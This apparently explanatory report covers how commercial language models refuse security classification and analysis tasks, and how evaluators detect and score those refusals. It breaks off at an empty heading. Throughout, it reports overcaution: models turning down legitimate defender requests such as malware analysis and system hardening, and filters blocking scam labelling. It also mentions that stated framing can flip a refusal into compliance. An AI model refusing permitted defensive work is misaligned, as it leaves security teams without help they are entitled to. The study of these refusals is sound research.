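# Refusals by commercial language models on security classification tasks, and how to score them

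## Labelling malicious content with a language model, and how the labels are scored

Phishing is fraud in which an email, text or web page imitates a trusted party, such as a bank or employer, to get a password or payment from the reader. Malware is software built to damage a computer or spy on its owner. Security teams have long used automatic classifiers to separate both from harmless material. They now also use large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which read an item and reply in text.

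The companies that sell these models also try to stop them from helping attackers. A phishing email looks the same whether a criminal or an analyst pastes it in, so a model sometimes declines to label it. Many cyber defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Refusals are a nuisance for analysts, and they also leave a benchmark with items that have a known right answer but no prediction to compare with it. How the evaluator handles those items can change a model's score and its rank.

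### From prompt to label

A conventional phishing detector learns from thousands of labelled examples, but a language model can classify items without them. The evaluator writes a prompt (an instruction in ordinary English), attaches the item and specifies the form of the answer. A short program, the parser, then converts the reply into a label. The evaluator repeats this for every item in a test set, a collection whose correct labels are already known, and counts how often the model's labels match the correct ones.

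Malik, Ahmad, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *JEV vs. LLMs*, followed this pattern with 1,500 emails, 740 phishing and 760 legitimate. They sent the emails to three language models and to Jev 1.13, a decision model that returns a label directly instead of prose. The language models had to give a label of either "phishing" or "legitimate", a confidence between 0 and 1, and a short reason, each on its own line. The parser looked for the label line and, if it found none, took whichever of the two words came first in the reply. It marked replies with neither word as "unknown". The scores exclude these unknowns and any requests that still failed after several tries.

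Scoring a reply by its first matching word can count a refusal as a correct answer. The reply "I can't help with phishing emails" would be recorded as "phishing", and it would earn a point if the email was phishing.

Other studies ask the model for less. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Zero-shot and Few-shot Phishing URL Detection* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) gave models a bare web address and told them to respond only with 0 for phishing or 1 for legitimate. It capped replies at ten tokens (word fragments), which leaves no room for a reason and little for a refusal. *LLM-Powered Intent-Based Categorization of Phishing Emails* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2025) asked for a yes or no and a short justification. Without being given examples, the two commercial models it tested, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, classified 97% and 96% of its 100 emails correctly.

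The wording of the prompt also matters. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) compared a plain request for a label with a prompt that listed five warning signs, such as an urgent tone and suspicious links. The plain request did better on average, but only 20 of the 200 test emails in that comparison were phishing, so the gap is a rough indication.

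Classification tasks also differ widely in how much hostile material they put in front of the model. The records that Malik and colleagues used contain a sender address, a subject line and a few counts and flags, such as the number of spelling errors and whether there is a link, but no message body. At the other extreme, Ji and Kim (2025), in *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, supplied the address, the page code and a screenshot for each of 19,131 phishing sites and 243 benign ones. For malware, the item may be a piece of code or a report of what a suspicious file did when someone ran it in isolation.

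Ji and Kim also needed more than two categories for the replies, and sorted them into phishing, benign, uncertain and blocked. GPT-4.1's replies were uncertain for 54 of the 243 benign pages, more than a fifth, so a two-label task can leave many items without either label even when there are no refusals.

Even a low refusal rate can leave many emails unlabelled at the scale on which researchers now work. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) uses 2.9 million valid phishing emails, collected over 13 months, and a commercial GPT model to classify email content. A model that refused to classify one email in a hundred in a collection that size would leave 29,000 without a label.

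### Labelling, explaining and writing

A model might receive three requests: "Is this email phishing?", "How does this malware survive a restart?" and "Write an email that tricks customers of this bank into giving up their passwords." These call for quite different outputs, but a filter based only on words would have trouble telling them apart because they share a vocabulary.

The answer to the labelling request is one word, and the user already has the dangerous text. An explanation of malware gives more detail, some of which could also help an attacker, but the malware already exists and a defender has to understand it to remove it. Only the request to write the email requires the model to produce new harmful output.

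Providers' own rules make roughly this distinction. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) prohibits the malicious compromise of computers and networks while supporting uses that strengthen cybersecurity. OpenAI says its access programme for security professionals covers defensive tasks including malware analysis and detection engineering, which means writing rules that spot attacks. The closest rule to the case of labelling is in OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises the rule as prohibiting a model from generating restricted content, such as hazardous information, but allowing it to transform such content when the user supplies it. Labelling an email that the user pasted in would therefore seem to be permitted.

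The line between legitimate and malicious requests is harder to apply than to define, because the same words can serve either purpose. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "how does this persistence mechanism work?", which a defender and an attacker would both ask. Persistence is malware's ability to stay on a machine. The study used prompts from student teams defending live systems in a national competition, so every request was legitimate, but the models still refused some of them.

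There is also direct evidence that labelling and writing are separate behaviours inside a model. *GuardPhish* (Mishra, Varshney and Sahithi, 2026) gave open-source models running offline each request for phishing material twice, first to classify and then as an instruction to carry out. Models that recognised up to 96% of the phishing requests still fulfilled them, in as many as 98.5% of cases for voice scams. These models ran without a provider's filters, so the figures do not carry over to commercial services, but they do show that a model can label a request correctly and still fulfil it. A model that refuses to label a phishing email makes the opposite mistake, treating a request to classify the text as a request to write it.

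Models can also mislabel text because of its vocabulary. Mishra and colleagues found that models often marked benign requests as phishing when the requests were about defending against it, such as how to recognise look-alike web addresses. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, wrongly flagged 26% of the benign requests, while Gemma 2 27B, a larger model from Google, flagged about 5%.

A refusal from a commercial model can come from the model itself, which the provider has trained to turn down harmful requests, or from a safety classifier, a separate AI system that the provider runs alongside the model and that can stop a request or a response. Anthropic's developer page *Handle streaming refusals* has separate entries for the two, and OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* describes a similar pairing of trained refusals with automated monitors. Removing one layer leaves the other in place.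 In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI offers approved defenders its GPT-5.6 Sol model without the system-level safeguards, but acknowledges that the model will still refuse some requests, such as help with break-in tests on production systems. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that benign cybersecurity work can also trigger the separate classifier.

### Scoring the labels

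In this example, Model B labels a test set of 1,000 messages, of which 200 are phishing and 800 are benign. By convention, phishing is the "positive" class, so a positive is a message the model labels as phishing. Each message falls into one of four cells, depending on its true class and the model's label.

| | Model B answers "phishing" | Model B answers "benign" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message is phishing | 180 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) | 200 |
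| Message is benign | 24 false positives (FP) | 776 true negatives (TN) | 800 |
| Total | 204 | 796 | 1,000 |

A false negative is a phishing message labelled harmless, and a false positive is a harmless message labelled phishing. Correctly labelled phishing messages are true positives, and correctly labelled harmless ones are true negatives. The usual metrics are all ratios of these four counts.

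| Metric | Formula | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 956 / 1,000 = 95.6% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 180 / 200 = 90.0% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 180 / 204 = 88.2% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 24 / 800 = 3.0% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 360 / 404 = 89.1% |

Accuracy is the share of all messages that the model labelled correctly. It is the easiest measure to understand but often the least informative. A program that labelled every message benign would score 80% on this test set without catching any phishing messages.

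Recall is the share of phishing messages caught, so that program's failure shows up as a recall of zero. Precision is the share of alarms that were justified, which matters to whoever has to check them. The false positive rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of benign messages, not by the number of alarms.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average is. A program that flagged all 1,000 messages would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 20%. The ordinary average would be 60%, but F1 would be 33%. The F1 formula does not include true negatives, so a model gets no direct credit for the messages it correctly labels as benign.

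A system can therefore have a good F1 and still raise too many false alarms. In the comparison by Malik and colleagues, Jev 1.13 had the best accuracy (79.7%), precision (71.4%), recall (98.0%) and F1 (82.6%) of the four systems. We can calculate from these percentages that it caught 725 of 740 phishing emails but also flagged 290 of 760 legitimate ones, a false positive rate of 38%, which is too high for most mail systems.

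The last quantity is the base rate, the share of items that are malicious, which is 20% in the 1,000-message test set. Recall and the false positive rate are each calculated from one class only, so a change in the base rate does not in itself change them. Precision depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose Model B kept its 90% recall and 3% false positive rate on a stream of 10,000 messages of which only 1% were phishing. It would catch 90 of the 100 phishing messages and wrongly flag 297 of the 9,900 benign ones. Precision would drop from 88% to 23%, and accuracy would rise slightly, to 96.9%.

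Hasan and BusiReddyGari saw this effect with real models. They built test sets of 1,000 web addresses with 1% or 10% phishing. In one pair of samples, GPT-4o's accuracy without examples was 0.917 at 1% phishing and 0.902 at 10%, while its F1 rose from 0.559 to 0.785. The exact values are imprecise because a set with 1% phishing has only ten phishing addresses, but the scores changed in the direction expected from the arithmetic.

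Their F1 is also calculated differently from the one in the table above. They macro-averaged it, computing F1 once with phishing as the positive class and once with legitimate as the positive class, then taking the mean. With the same answers, Model B would score 93.2% by that method instead of 89.1%. Two F1 scores are comparable only if the evaluators computed them in the same way on a similar mix of items.

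These formulas all assume that each message falls into one of the four cells, as all of Model B's messages do. A message for which a model returns no usable label belongs in none of them, and researchers have handled such messages in incompatible ways. Malik and colleagues dropped them before scoring, as did Hasan and BusiReddyGari, whereas Eilertsen and colleagues kept them. One of the models Eilertsen and colleagues tested, the small open-source Qwen 7B, failed to answer in the requested format in some tasks, and they recorded an accuracy of 0%. If they had dropped the malformed replies, there might have been no replies left to score.

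Refusals and badly formatted replies are different, but both leave a message without a label. If a model declines to label one of the 200 phishing messages, the scorer has to decide whether recall should still divide by 200 or by 199. If it divides by 200, the scorer also has to decide whether to count that message as missed or stopped.

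## What counts as a refusal

A refusal is a response in which the model or its provider declines the task on policy or safety grounds and so returns no usable label. Both conditions have to hold. A reply that hits its length limit before reaching the label is not a refusal, because nobody declined the task. A reply that labels an email "phishing" and then warns the user about scams is not one either, because the model has done the task. Since a label can be missing for many reasons, the scorer needs to know the reason before deciding how to score the message.

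Researchers often use the word more broadly. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) include replies that decline only part of an instruction. They also include both replies where the model should not comply because the request is harmful and replies where it cannot comply because it lacks the information or the ability. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) argue for separating these two kinds. They tested models that answer questions from a supplied set of documents. A model given irrelevant documents may decline a harmful question only because it can't find the answer, and counting that as caution would make the model look safer than it is.

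The same distinction applies to labelling. "I can't tell from the subject line whether this is phishing" is an abstention, a response indicating that the model cannot decide. "I can't analyse phishing content" is a refusal. The evaluator sees only the stated reason, and some replies give none. A bare "I can't help with that" is better treated as a refusal, since it expresses no doubt about the email. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which used a language model to code 3,200 pairs of queries and responses, found that most models justify their refusals on ethical grounds.

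### Other reasons for a missing label

| What comes back | Example | Refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal written by the model | "I can't help with this request." | Yes |
| Provider block | An empty reply with a refusal code | Yes |
| Abstention | "There isn't enough information to decide." | No |
| Malformed output | A risk score of 7 where the prompt asked for a label | No |
| Truncation | A reply that reaches its length limit before the label | No |
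| Transport error | A time-out, a rate limit or a server fault | No |
| Evasive answer | "Always be careful with links in emails." | No, unless it also declines |
| Answer from a fallback model | A label, but from a second model | Yes, by the first model |

A tight length limit can make a refusal look like a truncated answer. A polite refusal can run past the ten-token cap that Hasan and BusiReddyGari used, and the API would then report only that the reply was too long.

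Transport errors, such as time-outs, are easier to separate from refusals because an evaluator who resends the item will probably get a label. Resending a refused request to the same model usually produces another refusal, according to Anthropic.

Evasive answers are the hardest to classify. A reply that gives general advice about links neither labels the email nor declines to label it, and the model may have misread the task. "It would be better to leave this message to your security team" is closer to a refusal, although it contains no word like "can't" or "won't". Evaluators need a written rule for such replies, and a workable one is to count a reply as a refusal only if a reader could point to the words in which the model declines the task.

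### Hard cases

The reply "I can't help with this phishing email" is a refusal, and the item should be left without a label. The reply seems to classify the email as phishing, but the model may only be repeating the prompt. If the prompt asks "Is this a phishing email?", the model could give the same reply about a newsletter.

An evaluator can use the benign items to test whether the phrase carries information. If the model also writes "this phishing email" when it declines harmless messages, the evaluator can't learn anything from it.

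"This is a phishing email, so I can't help you reply to it" counts as a classification, not a refusal, because it answers the question in the prompt and declines only something the user never requested. A label followed by a warning, such as "Phishing. Don't click any of the links, and report the message to your bank," also counts as a classification.

If a safety classifier stops a reply partway, it is more consistent to record a provider block and no label than to keep a label that has already arrived. Suppose the prompt asks for a label and then a reason, and the provider streams the reply, which means sending it piece by piece. The word "phishing" may arrive before the classifier stops the model in the middle of its reason. That label is complete and may well be correct, but Anthropic tells developers to discard any partial output after a refusal. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service,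 a streamed reply arrives in segments until the filter stops it, whereas an unstreamed reply that triggers the filter normally comes back with no content, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. A benchmark that kept partial labels could therefore record a label for an email when the reply is streamed and none when it isn't, even with the same model.

### What the API reports

Evaluators usually send items through an API, which lets their program send requests to the model and receive replies. Each reply has an HTTP status code (200 for success, 400 or above for an error) and fields that describe how the reply ended. Providers report refusals in different ways.

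Anthropic's API returns a safety classifier's refusal as a successful request, with status 200 and the `stop_reason` field set to "refusal". The content is an empty list if the classifier acted before the model produced any output. Another field gives the policy area, such as "cyber", but it can be empty. Anthropic warns developers that in batch jobs, where the evaluator submits many items together, a refused item comes back with the result "succeeded". Monitoring that counts only errors will therefore miss these refusals. Refusals that Claude itself writes arrive as ordinary text with no special marker, so a run with no "refusal" stop reasons may still contain refusals.

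OpenAI does mark refusals by the model. Each part of a message in its API has the type "output_text" or "refusal", and a refusal part holds the model's explanation. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* explains that the company added a refusal field along with a feature that forces replies into a fixed format, so that developers could detect a refusal that arrived in place of the expected output.

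The refusal field isn't fully reliable. In the developer forum thread *All "refusal" keys are null, even if refusal is true*, a user found that the model wrote "I'm sorry" inside a correctly formatted answer while the refusal field stayed empty. When the format allowed only an integer, the model couldn't apologize, and a reply in the thread shows a value of 0 with the refusal field still empty. If the format allows only "phishing" or "benign", a model that would otherwise refuse might similarly return a label.

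OpenAI's provider blocks on cybersecurity grounds are errors with the code `cyber_policy`. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes two situations that produce this code. If OpenAI has agreed to keep none of an organisation's data, the safeguards can stop a single suspicious request, sometimes partway through a streamed reply. OpenAI can also suspend any organisation's access to the model once suspicious activity passes a threshold, and later requests return the same error.

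A suspension could badly distort a benchmark. If it began after 600 of the 1,000 test messages, the remaining 400 would all look like refusals, even though no classifier had flagged any of them individually. They are provider blocks, but they don't show which messages the provider considers dangerous. A long unbroken run of `cyber_policy` errors is a sign of a suspension.

If the content filter on Microsoft Azure blocks the prompt, the request fails with status 400 and the code `content_filter`. If it blocks the model's reply, the request returns status 200 and `finish_reason` is set to "content_filter". When the filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, so the same email might be blocked in one run and not in the next.

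Google has two interfaces that report blocks differently. Google's *Safety and content filters* covers the older one, where a blocked prompt returns a `blockReason`, and a reply stopped by a content filter has the `finishReason` "SAFETY" and no content. In the newer Interactions API, both kinds of block return an error with status 400 and a code such as "safety" or "jailbreak", according to Google's *Safety settings*. The adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, so with default settings a refusal from these models is more likely to be ordinary text.

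| Service | Provider blocks the request | Provider blocks the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Status 200, stop reason "refusal", no content | The same, sometimes with partial text |
| OpenAI | Error code `cyber_policy` | The same error during the stream, or an incomplete response with the reason "content_filter" |
| Azure | Status 400, code `content_filter` | Status 200, finish reason "content_filter", usually no content |
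| Google, older interface | A `blockReason` in the prompt feedback | Finish reason "SAFETY", no content |
| Google, Interactions API | Status 400, with a code such as "safety" or "jailbreak" | Status 400, code "safety" |

When a reply reaches the token limit, OpenAI returns "max_output_tokens", Azure returns "length" and Google returns "MAX_TOKENS". These values differ from those for blocked replies, so an evaluator who saves the fields containing them can tell a blocked reply from a truncated one.

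Many evaluation programs save only the text of a model's reply. Such a program might send Claude an email to classify, then search the reply for "phishing" or "benign". If a safety classifier declines the request, the API still returns HTTP status 200, but the content is empty. The search finds neither word, so the program records a parse failure, as it would for a badly formatted answer. Google's sample code shows the same effect, with `None` as the text of a blocked response.

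A block that arrives as a 400 error may instead be counted as a connection problem. Either way, Malik and colleagues' procedure would leave the item out of the scores. Pydantic, which publishes tools for building applications on language models, has an option that makes blocks harder to overlook. It raises a specific error for a filtered reply, even if the reply contains text.

An empty reply doesn't prove that the model refused. In the Google developer forum thread *Gemini 3.0/2.5 API returns HTTP 200 with empty content*, a user reported empty replies with the normal finish reason "STOP". The usage data showed about 1,500 tokens of internal reasoning and no final answer. Such a reply should be counted as a malformed output if it has no block code.

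A fallback model can supply a good label after the first model has refused. At Anthropic, this happens only if the developer turns it on. The response then normally names the model that answered, and a log of attempts shows which model refused. In a streamed reply, the second model can continue from the first one's partial text, so a single answer may come from both. When a request needs extra safety checks, OpenAI lets some users manually retry it with a faster model that may be less capable. In both cases, the evaluator should record a refusal by the first model and decide separately which model gets credit for the label.

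### Detecting refusals in the text

API fields can't identify every refusal that a model writes itself, so the evaluator also has to examine the text. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes three common methods: searching for stock phrases, running a small classifier trained to spot refusals, and asking a general language model to judge each reply. The phrase search typically uses regular expressions, patterns that match text such as "I cannot" or "I'm unable".

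Phrase searches can miss a large share of refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, tested a list of 31 phrases on 200 responses from 32 models. Human annotators identified 94 refusals, and the phrase list missed 41 of them, mostly because the models declined in indirect language. Its precision was 93%, so it rarely flagged a reply that wasn't a refusal. These figures imply a measured refusal rate of 28.5%, when the true rate was 47%. A language model fine-tuned to judge refusals did much better, with 92.6% recall and 87% precision, implying a measured rate of 50%.

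Phrase matching does better in other tests. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), phrase matching agreed with human annotators on 90% of replies, compared with 96.3% for WildGuard, a trained classifier. But that comparison leaves out replies on which the annotators disagreed, which are presumably the hardest to classify. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses phrase matching, citing earlier work in which it came close to human judgement on XSTest, a set of safe prompts for measuring over-refusal. The paper also tried Llama Guard 3, a classifier that rates content as safe or harmful, which usually counted fewer refusals than phrase matching did.

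The results probably differ because some models' refusals are more formulaic than others. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* found one exception to its pattern, a base model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions. Phrase matching gave a refusal rate of 0.4% for that model and Llama Guard gave 3.2%, probably because base models don't reliably use the standard wording. A list of phrases drawn from the tested models' own refusals should therefore work better than a generic one. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, built their list from the replies each model repeated most often, and it identified about 72% of all responses as refusals without a judge.

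In security tasks, an ordinary answer can contain a refusal phrase. "I cannot find any signs of phishing" is a benign label, but it matches "I cannot". An explanation that quotes an email beginning "I'm sorry for the delay" matches another common pattern, "I'm sorry". Phrase matching had high precision in the biosecurity test, but it may not on replies like these.

Models used as judges tend to make the opposite mistake, labelling too many replies as refusals. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) compared a panel of three automatic judges with the majority view of three people on 50 responses. The panel matched the majority on 45 and labelled the other five as refusals when the majority did not. The people had split two to one on each of those five.

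*The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of cultural knowledge, used a phrase search and a small language model as judge to identify refusals. Three people then reviewed 500 of the replies marked as refusals and found that 27.2% contained a substantive answer. An automatic screen, checked against those reviewers, flagged 36.5% of all 218,901 supposed refusals as probable mistakes. In a labelling benchmark, errors of this kind would throw away valid labels whenever a model added a warning.

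Judges have trouble with these mixed replies partly because people do too. Khorramrouz and Levy asked models to produce offensive text about different groups and sorted the replies into compliance, refusal and partial refusal (complying but adding a disclaimer or an ethical objection). Two annotators checked 500 of them. Their agreement was 97.21% for refusals, 78.57% for compliance and only 48.57% for partial refusals. Overall agreement was still 95.8%, because 86% of the sample were plain refusals. The automatic method had an F1 of about 98% on refusals but only about 55% on each of the other two categories. A single accuracy figure for a refusal detector can therefore hide poor performance on mixed replies.

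Von Recum and colleagues handle disagreement among annotators by counting a reply as a refusal if the share who call it one reaches a chosen threshold. With four annotators, a reply with two votes is a refusal at a threshold of 50% but not at 75%, so the measured refusal rate depends on the threshold the researchers choose. Any published count, such as the 291 refusals in 2,390 conversations that Campbell and colleagues report, depends on the detection method as well as on the models.

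Labelling benchmarks can avoid much of this difficulty, because a partial refusal either contains a label or it doesn't. The evaluator can first use the API fields to set aside blocks, truncations and errors, then search strictly for a label in the required place. Replies with a label there count as answered, even if they include a warning. Only the remaining replies need an automated judge, or a person if there are few of them. The API check is necessary because published tests of judges may not cover blocked replies. *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, for instance, excluded empty outputs from its comparison with human judgement.

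### Unprocessed emails in the SANS study

Sometimes the records don't support a diagnosis. *How Many LLMs Does it Take to Classify a Suspicious Email?* (Bartell, 2026), a study for the SANS Technology Institute, a cybersecurity college, tested the public versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini. Each received the same prompts and the same 2,000 human-written emails, some legitimate and some suspicious, in six runs.

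ChatGPT accepted the whole dataset but scored and categorised the emails inconsistently. Copilot processed fewer emails but was accurate and reliable on those it evaluated. Gemini's output was inconsistent and sometimes partial or malformed.

Some of Copilot's missing emails may have been refusals, but the gaps could also have come from a limit on upload size or reply length, or from a fault in the service. Bartell's abstract doesn't attribute them to any of these causes, and a chat window doesn't normally show the stop reasons that an API returns. The missing emails should therefore count as missing predictions of unknown cause. Copilot's good results cover only the emails it processed, and its accuracy on the full set could be quite different if the ones it skipped were mostly suspicious.

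## How often models refuse security work

Refusal rates on security work range from zero to 100%, and much of that spread comes from differences between tasks. Commercial models rarely refuse to classify a message as phishing or legitimate. They refuse more often when the request involves malware or attack tools, and some models released in 2026 refuse nearly every request to break into a system, even as an exercise.

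### Labelling phishing and scams

Ji and Kim counted refusals directly, in their "blocked" category. The two commercial models they tested, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, refused none of the 19,131 phishing sites or the 243 benign ones. Three of the four open models also refused none. The fourth, Meta's Llama, refused 196 phishing sites, about 1%, and no benign ones.

Ji and Kim ran Llama on their own hardware, so these refusals came from the model, not a provider's filter. The subject of the page seems to have mattered more than the fact that it was phishing. Of the 196 pages it refused, 176 belonged to social media platforms and 47 were connected to sexually explicit content (some had both). Llama answered for almost 19,000 other phishing sites.

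Llama refused none of the 243 benign sites, but this is only weak evidence that it treats them differently from phishing sites. At a refusal rate of 1%, we would expect two or three refusals, but would see none about 8% of the time. The commercial models' lack of refusals on 19,131 phishing sites is stronger evidence of a low refusal rate, because a model that refused even one site in 5,000 would almost certainly have refused at least one of them.

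GPT-5 did refuse some scam messages in a larger and more recent test. Lu, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, collected 175,430 scam conversations that Reddit users had posted as screenshots between June 2020 and December 2025. They sent the text to GPT-5 through Microsoft's Azure service, asked "Does this text look like a scam or not?" and allowed only two answers. The service refused 6,149 of the conversations, or 3.5%, because of "inappropriate content" such as profanity. Lu and colleagues point out that a scammer could exploit this by adding a swear word to the message.

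The 3.5% figure covers more than phishing. About half of the conversations were scams meant to draw the victim into a long exchange, such as a fake romance, rather than to get a click on a link. All of the conversations were scams, so the figure doesn't show whether GPT-5 would refuse an equally coarse conversation between friends.

Azure's content filter, rather than GPT-5 itself, may have produced these refusals. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, the closely related GPT-5.1 sorted 2,898,398 phishing emails by theme, including 346,074 romance emails and 20,435 extortion emails. The published counts for the 15 themes and for emails with too little content to classify add up to the full total, leaving no emails unaccounted for as refusals. However, the researchers may have resubmitted emails that the model declined, so the counts don't establish a refusal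 rate of zero. The request was also easier to accept, since the model had to name the theme of a known phishing email rather than judge whether the email was phishing.

*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2025) comes closer to the usual labelling task. In the current version of the paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to label 23,100 emails as phishing, spam or valid. The paper doesn't mention refusals, which could mean that there were none or that nobody counted them.

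We found no measured refusal rate for a 2026 commercial model on the plain phishing-or-benign question. The closest figure is the 3.5% for GPT-5, a 2025 model. Newer models may still refuse often, even when the answer is a single label. In *BioFirewall* (2026), a biosecurity test, Claude Sonnet 5 refused 94 of 200 requests to screen a biological sequence.

### Requests from a cyber defence competition

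Defenders also ask models to secure servers, investigate break-ins and analyze malware. CyberSecEval 2, a 2024 collection of security tests, was an early attempt to measure over-refusal in this field. It includes a false refusal rate, the share of legitimate requests that a model declines. Campbell and colleagues describe its challenges as synthetic, and their own study uses real requests from a student competition.

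The 2,390 conversations, each a single prompt and reply, come from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams face professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, refused 6.6%.

The differences between tasks were larger than the differences between models.

| Task | Share refused |
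|---|---|
| System hardening (changing settings to make a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Campbell and colleagues argue that models refuse most often when a task requires the defender to discuss attacks. That fits the high refusal rate for malware analysis and the low rate for log analysis, but it doesn't explain why system hardening has the highest rate. Each prompt went into the first category whose keywords it matched, so a question about locking down a server after a virus infection would count as malware analysis.

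The 34.3% covers any request to examine malicious software or reverse-engineer it (work out how it operates from the finished program), so it is not a refusal rate for malware labelling specifically.

### Attack vocabulary and claims of authorisation

Campbell and colleagues also searched the prompts for 11 words associated with attacks, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". The models refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained at least one of these words and 11.2% of the rest, a ratio of 2.72.

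The ratio is large, but we calculate from the percentages that only about 120 of the 2,390 prompts contained any of the 11 listed words. Those prompts account for about 36 of the 291 refusals. The other 255 or so came in reply to prompts with none of the words.

The paper's abstract describes the two groups of prompts as semantically equivalent, but the prompts are not rewordings of each other. A student who writes "payload" is probably asking for something different from a student who writes "firewall". The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from the word and how much from the request.

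More surprisingly, the models refused at a higher rate when students said that they had permission for the work or were on the "blue team", the defending side in a security exercise. The models refused 21.8% of these prompts, compared with 11.6% of prompts without such a statement. Among prompts that contained an attack word, the refusal rate was 50.0% with a statement of authorisation and 28.7% without one. The 50.0% seems to be based on only about ten prompts.

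One possible reason is that attackers often pretend to have permission, so models may have learned to associate such claims with misuse. To test whether the claim itself made a difference, Campbell and colleagues had a language model rewrite the prompts to remove it but keep the technical request. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

This is better evidence than a comparison between different prompts, but it isn't conclusive. The fall amounts to about ten refusals, and a model may answer a prompt on the second attempt after refusing it on the first. Rewriting a prompt can also change more than the claim. In the published example, a student wants a tool that tries default passwords on every web application on a network "to train our cyber athletes". The new version says the purpose is to "enhance our skills".

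The same example shows that a legitimate request in this dataset can still be for an attack tool. Campbell and colleagues count every refusal as unwarranted because every prompt came from an authorised competition, but a model given only the prompt cannot check where it came from.

The stated purpose of a request can also affect whether a model refuses it. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives two requests to find files in a company's cloud storage that probably contain passwords, download them and delete the access logs. The requests differ only in their opening words, but three leading models refused one and complied with the other. This is a single pair, but it suggests that some models give more weight to the user's description of the task than to the task itself.

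### Predicting refusals from the whole prompt

If the 11 attack words account for few of the refusals, something else about the prompts must account for the rest. To look for it, Campbell and colleagues turned each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. Texts on similar subjects have similar embeddings. They then trained a classifier to predict from the embedding whether a model had refused the prompt, and tested it on prompts left out of the training data.

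They measured the classifier's success by AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen refused prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Information given to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Embedding and annotations | 0.842 |
| Embedding only | 0.827 |
| All annotations | 0.669 |
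| Which model replied | 0.623 |
| Attack words and statements of authorisation | 0.572 |
| Task category | 0.569 |

The embedding predicts refusals far better than the attack words and statements of authorisation do, and adding the annotations improves the prediction only slightly. Refused prompts also tend to resemble one another. On average, 32.7% of the ten prompts closest in meaning to a refused prompt were also refused, compared with 12.3% of the ten closest to an answered prompt. Campbell and colleagues conclude that refusals depend on how close a request is in meaning to harmful content, not only on particular words.

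The evidence for the first part of that conclusion is indirect. The analysis shows that refused prompts have something in common, but Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what it is, and the analysis doesn't measure the prompts' distance from harmful content.

The explicit features also score low partly because the 11 attack words are rare. They appear in about 12% of the refused prompts and 4% of the answered ones. For a yes-or-no feature, the AUC is 1 plus the difference between those shares, divided by 2, or (1 + 0.12 − 0.04) / 2 = 0.54. A word list that misses 88% of refusals can't score much better, however strongly its words affect refusals. Embeddings also encode vocabulary, so words that aren't on the list could still be triggering refusals.

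The low AUC for task category probably has a similar cause. Refusal rates range from zero to 43.8% across the categories, so category would predict refusal well if many prompts were in the categories with the highest or lowest rates. The AUC of 0.569 suggests that few were, and that the highest rates in the task table come from small groups.

### How accurate the competition figures are

All these rates depend on a search that counts a reply as a refusal if it contains phrases such as "potentially malicious" or "could be used for". A helpful explanation of a suspicious file could easily contain either phrase, which may have inflated the refusal rate for malware analysis in particular. Campbell and colleagues also count replies that give only generic advice as refusals, so their definition is broader than a plain refusal to do the task.

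Three readers checked the search for refusals by reading 200 replies. The search marked 100 replies as refusals, while at least two of the three readers judged 70 to be refusals. The two methods agreed on 80% of the replies, so 35 of the 100 marked replies weren't refusals and 5 of the 100 unmarked ones were.

Campbell and colleagues infer that their published rates are upper bounds, but this depends on how they chose the 200 replies. They describe the sample as random, yet it contained 100 replies marked as refusals, when a random sample should contain about 24 at the overall rate of 12.2%. The sample therefore probably included extra refusals.

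Suppose half the sample came from the replies marked as refusals and half from the rest. At the same error rates, about 100 of the 291 marked replies in the full dataset, or a third, would be ordinary answers, and about 105 of the other 2,099 replies would be missed refusals. These errors would nearly cancel out, so the overall refusal rate would still be about 12%. That rate would be more reliable than the comparisons between tasks and wordings, which depend on classifying individual replies correctly.

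All three models also date from 2024, and providers have since released models that are much better at hacking and have tighter controls on security requests.

### Defence and attack with 2026 models

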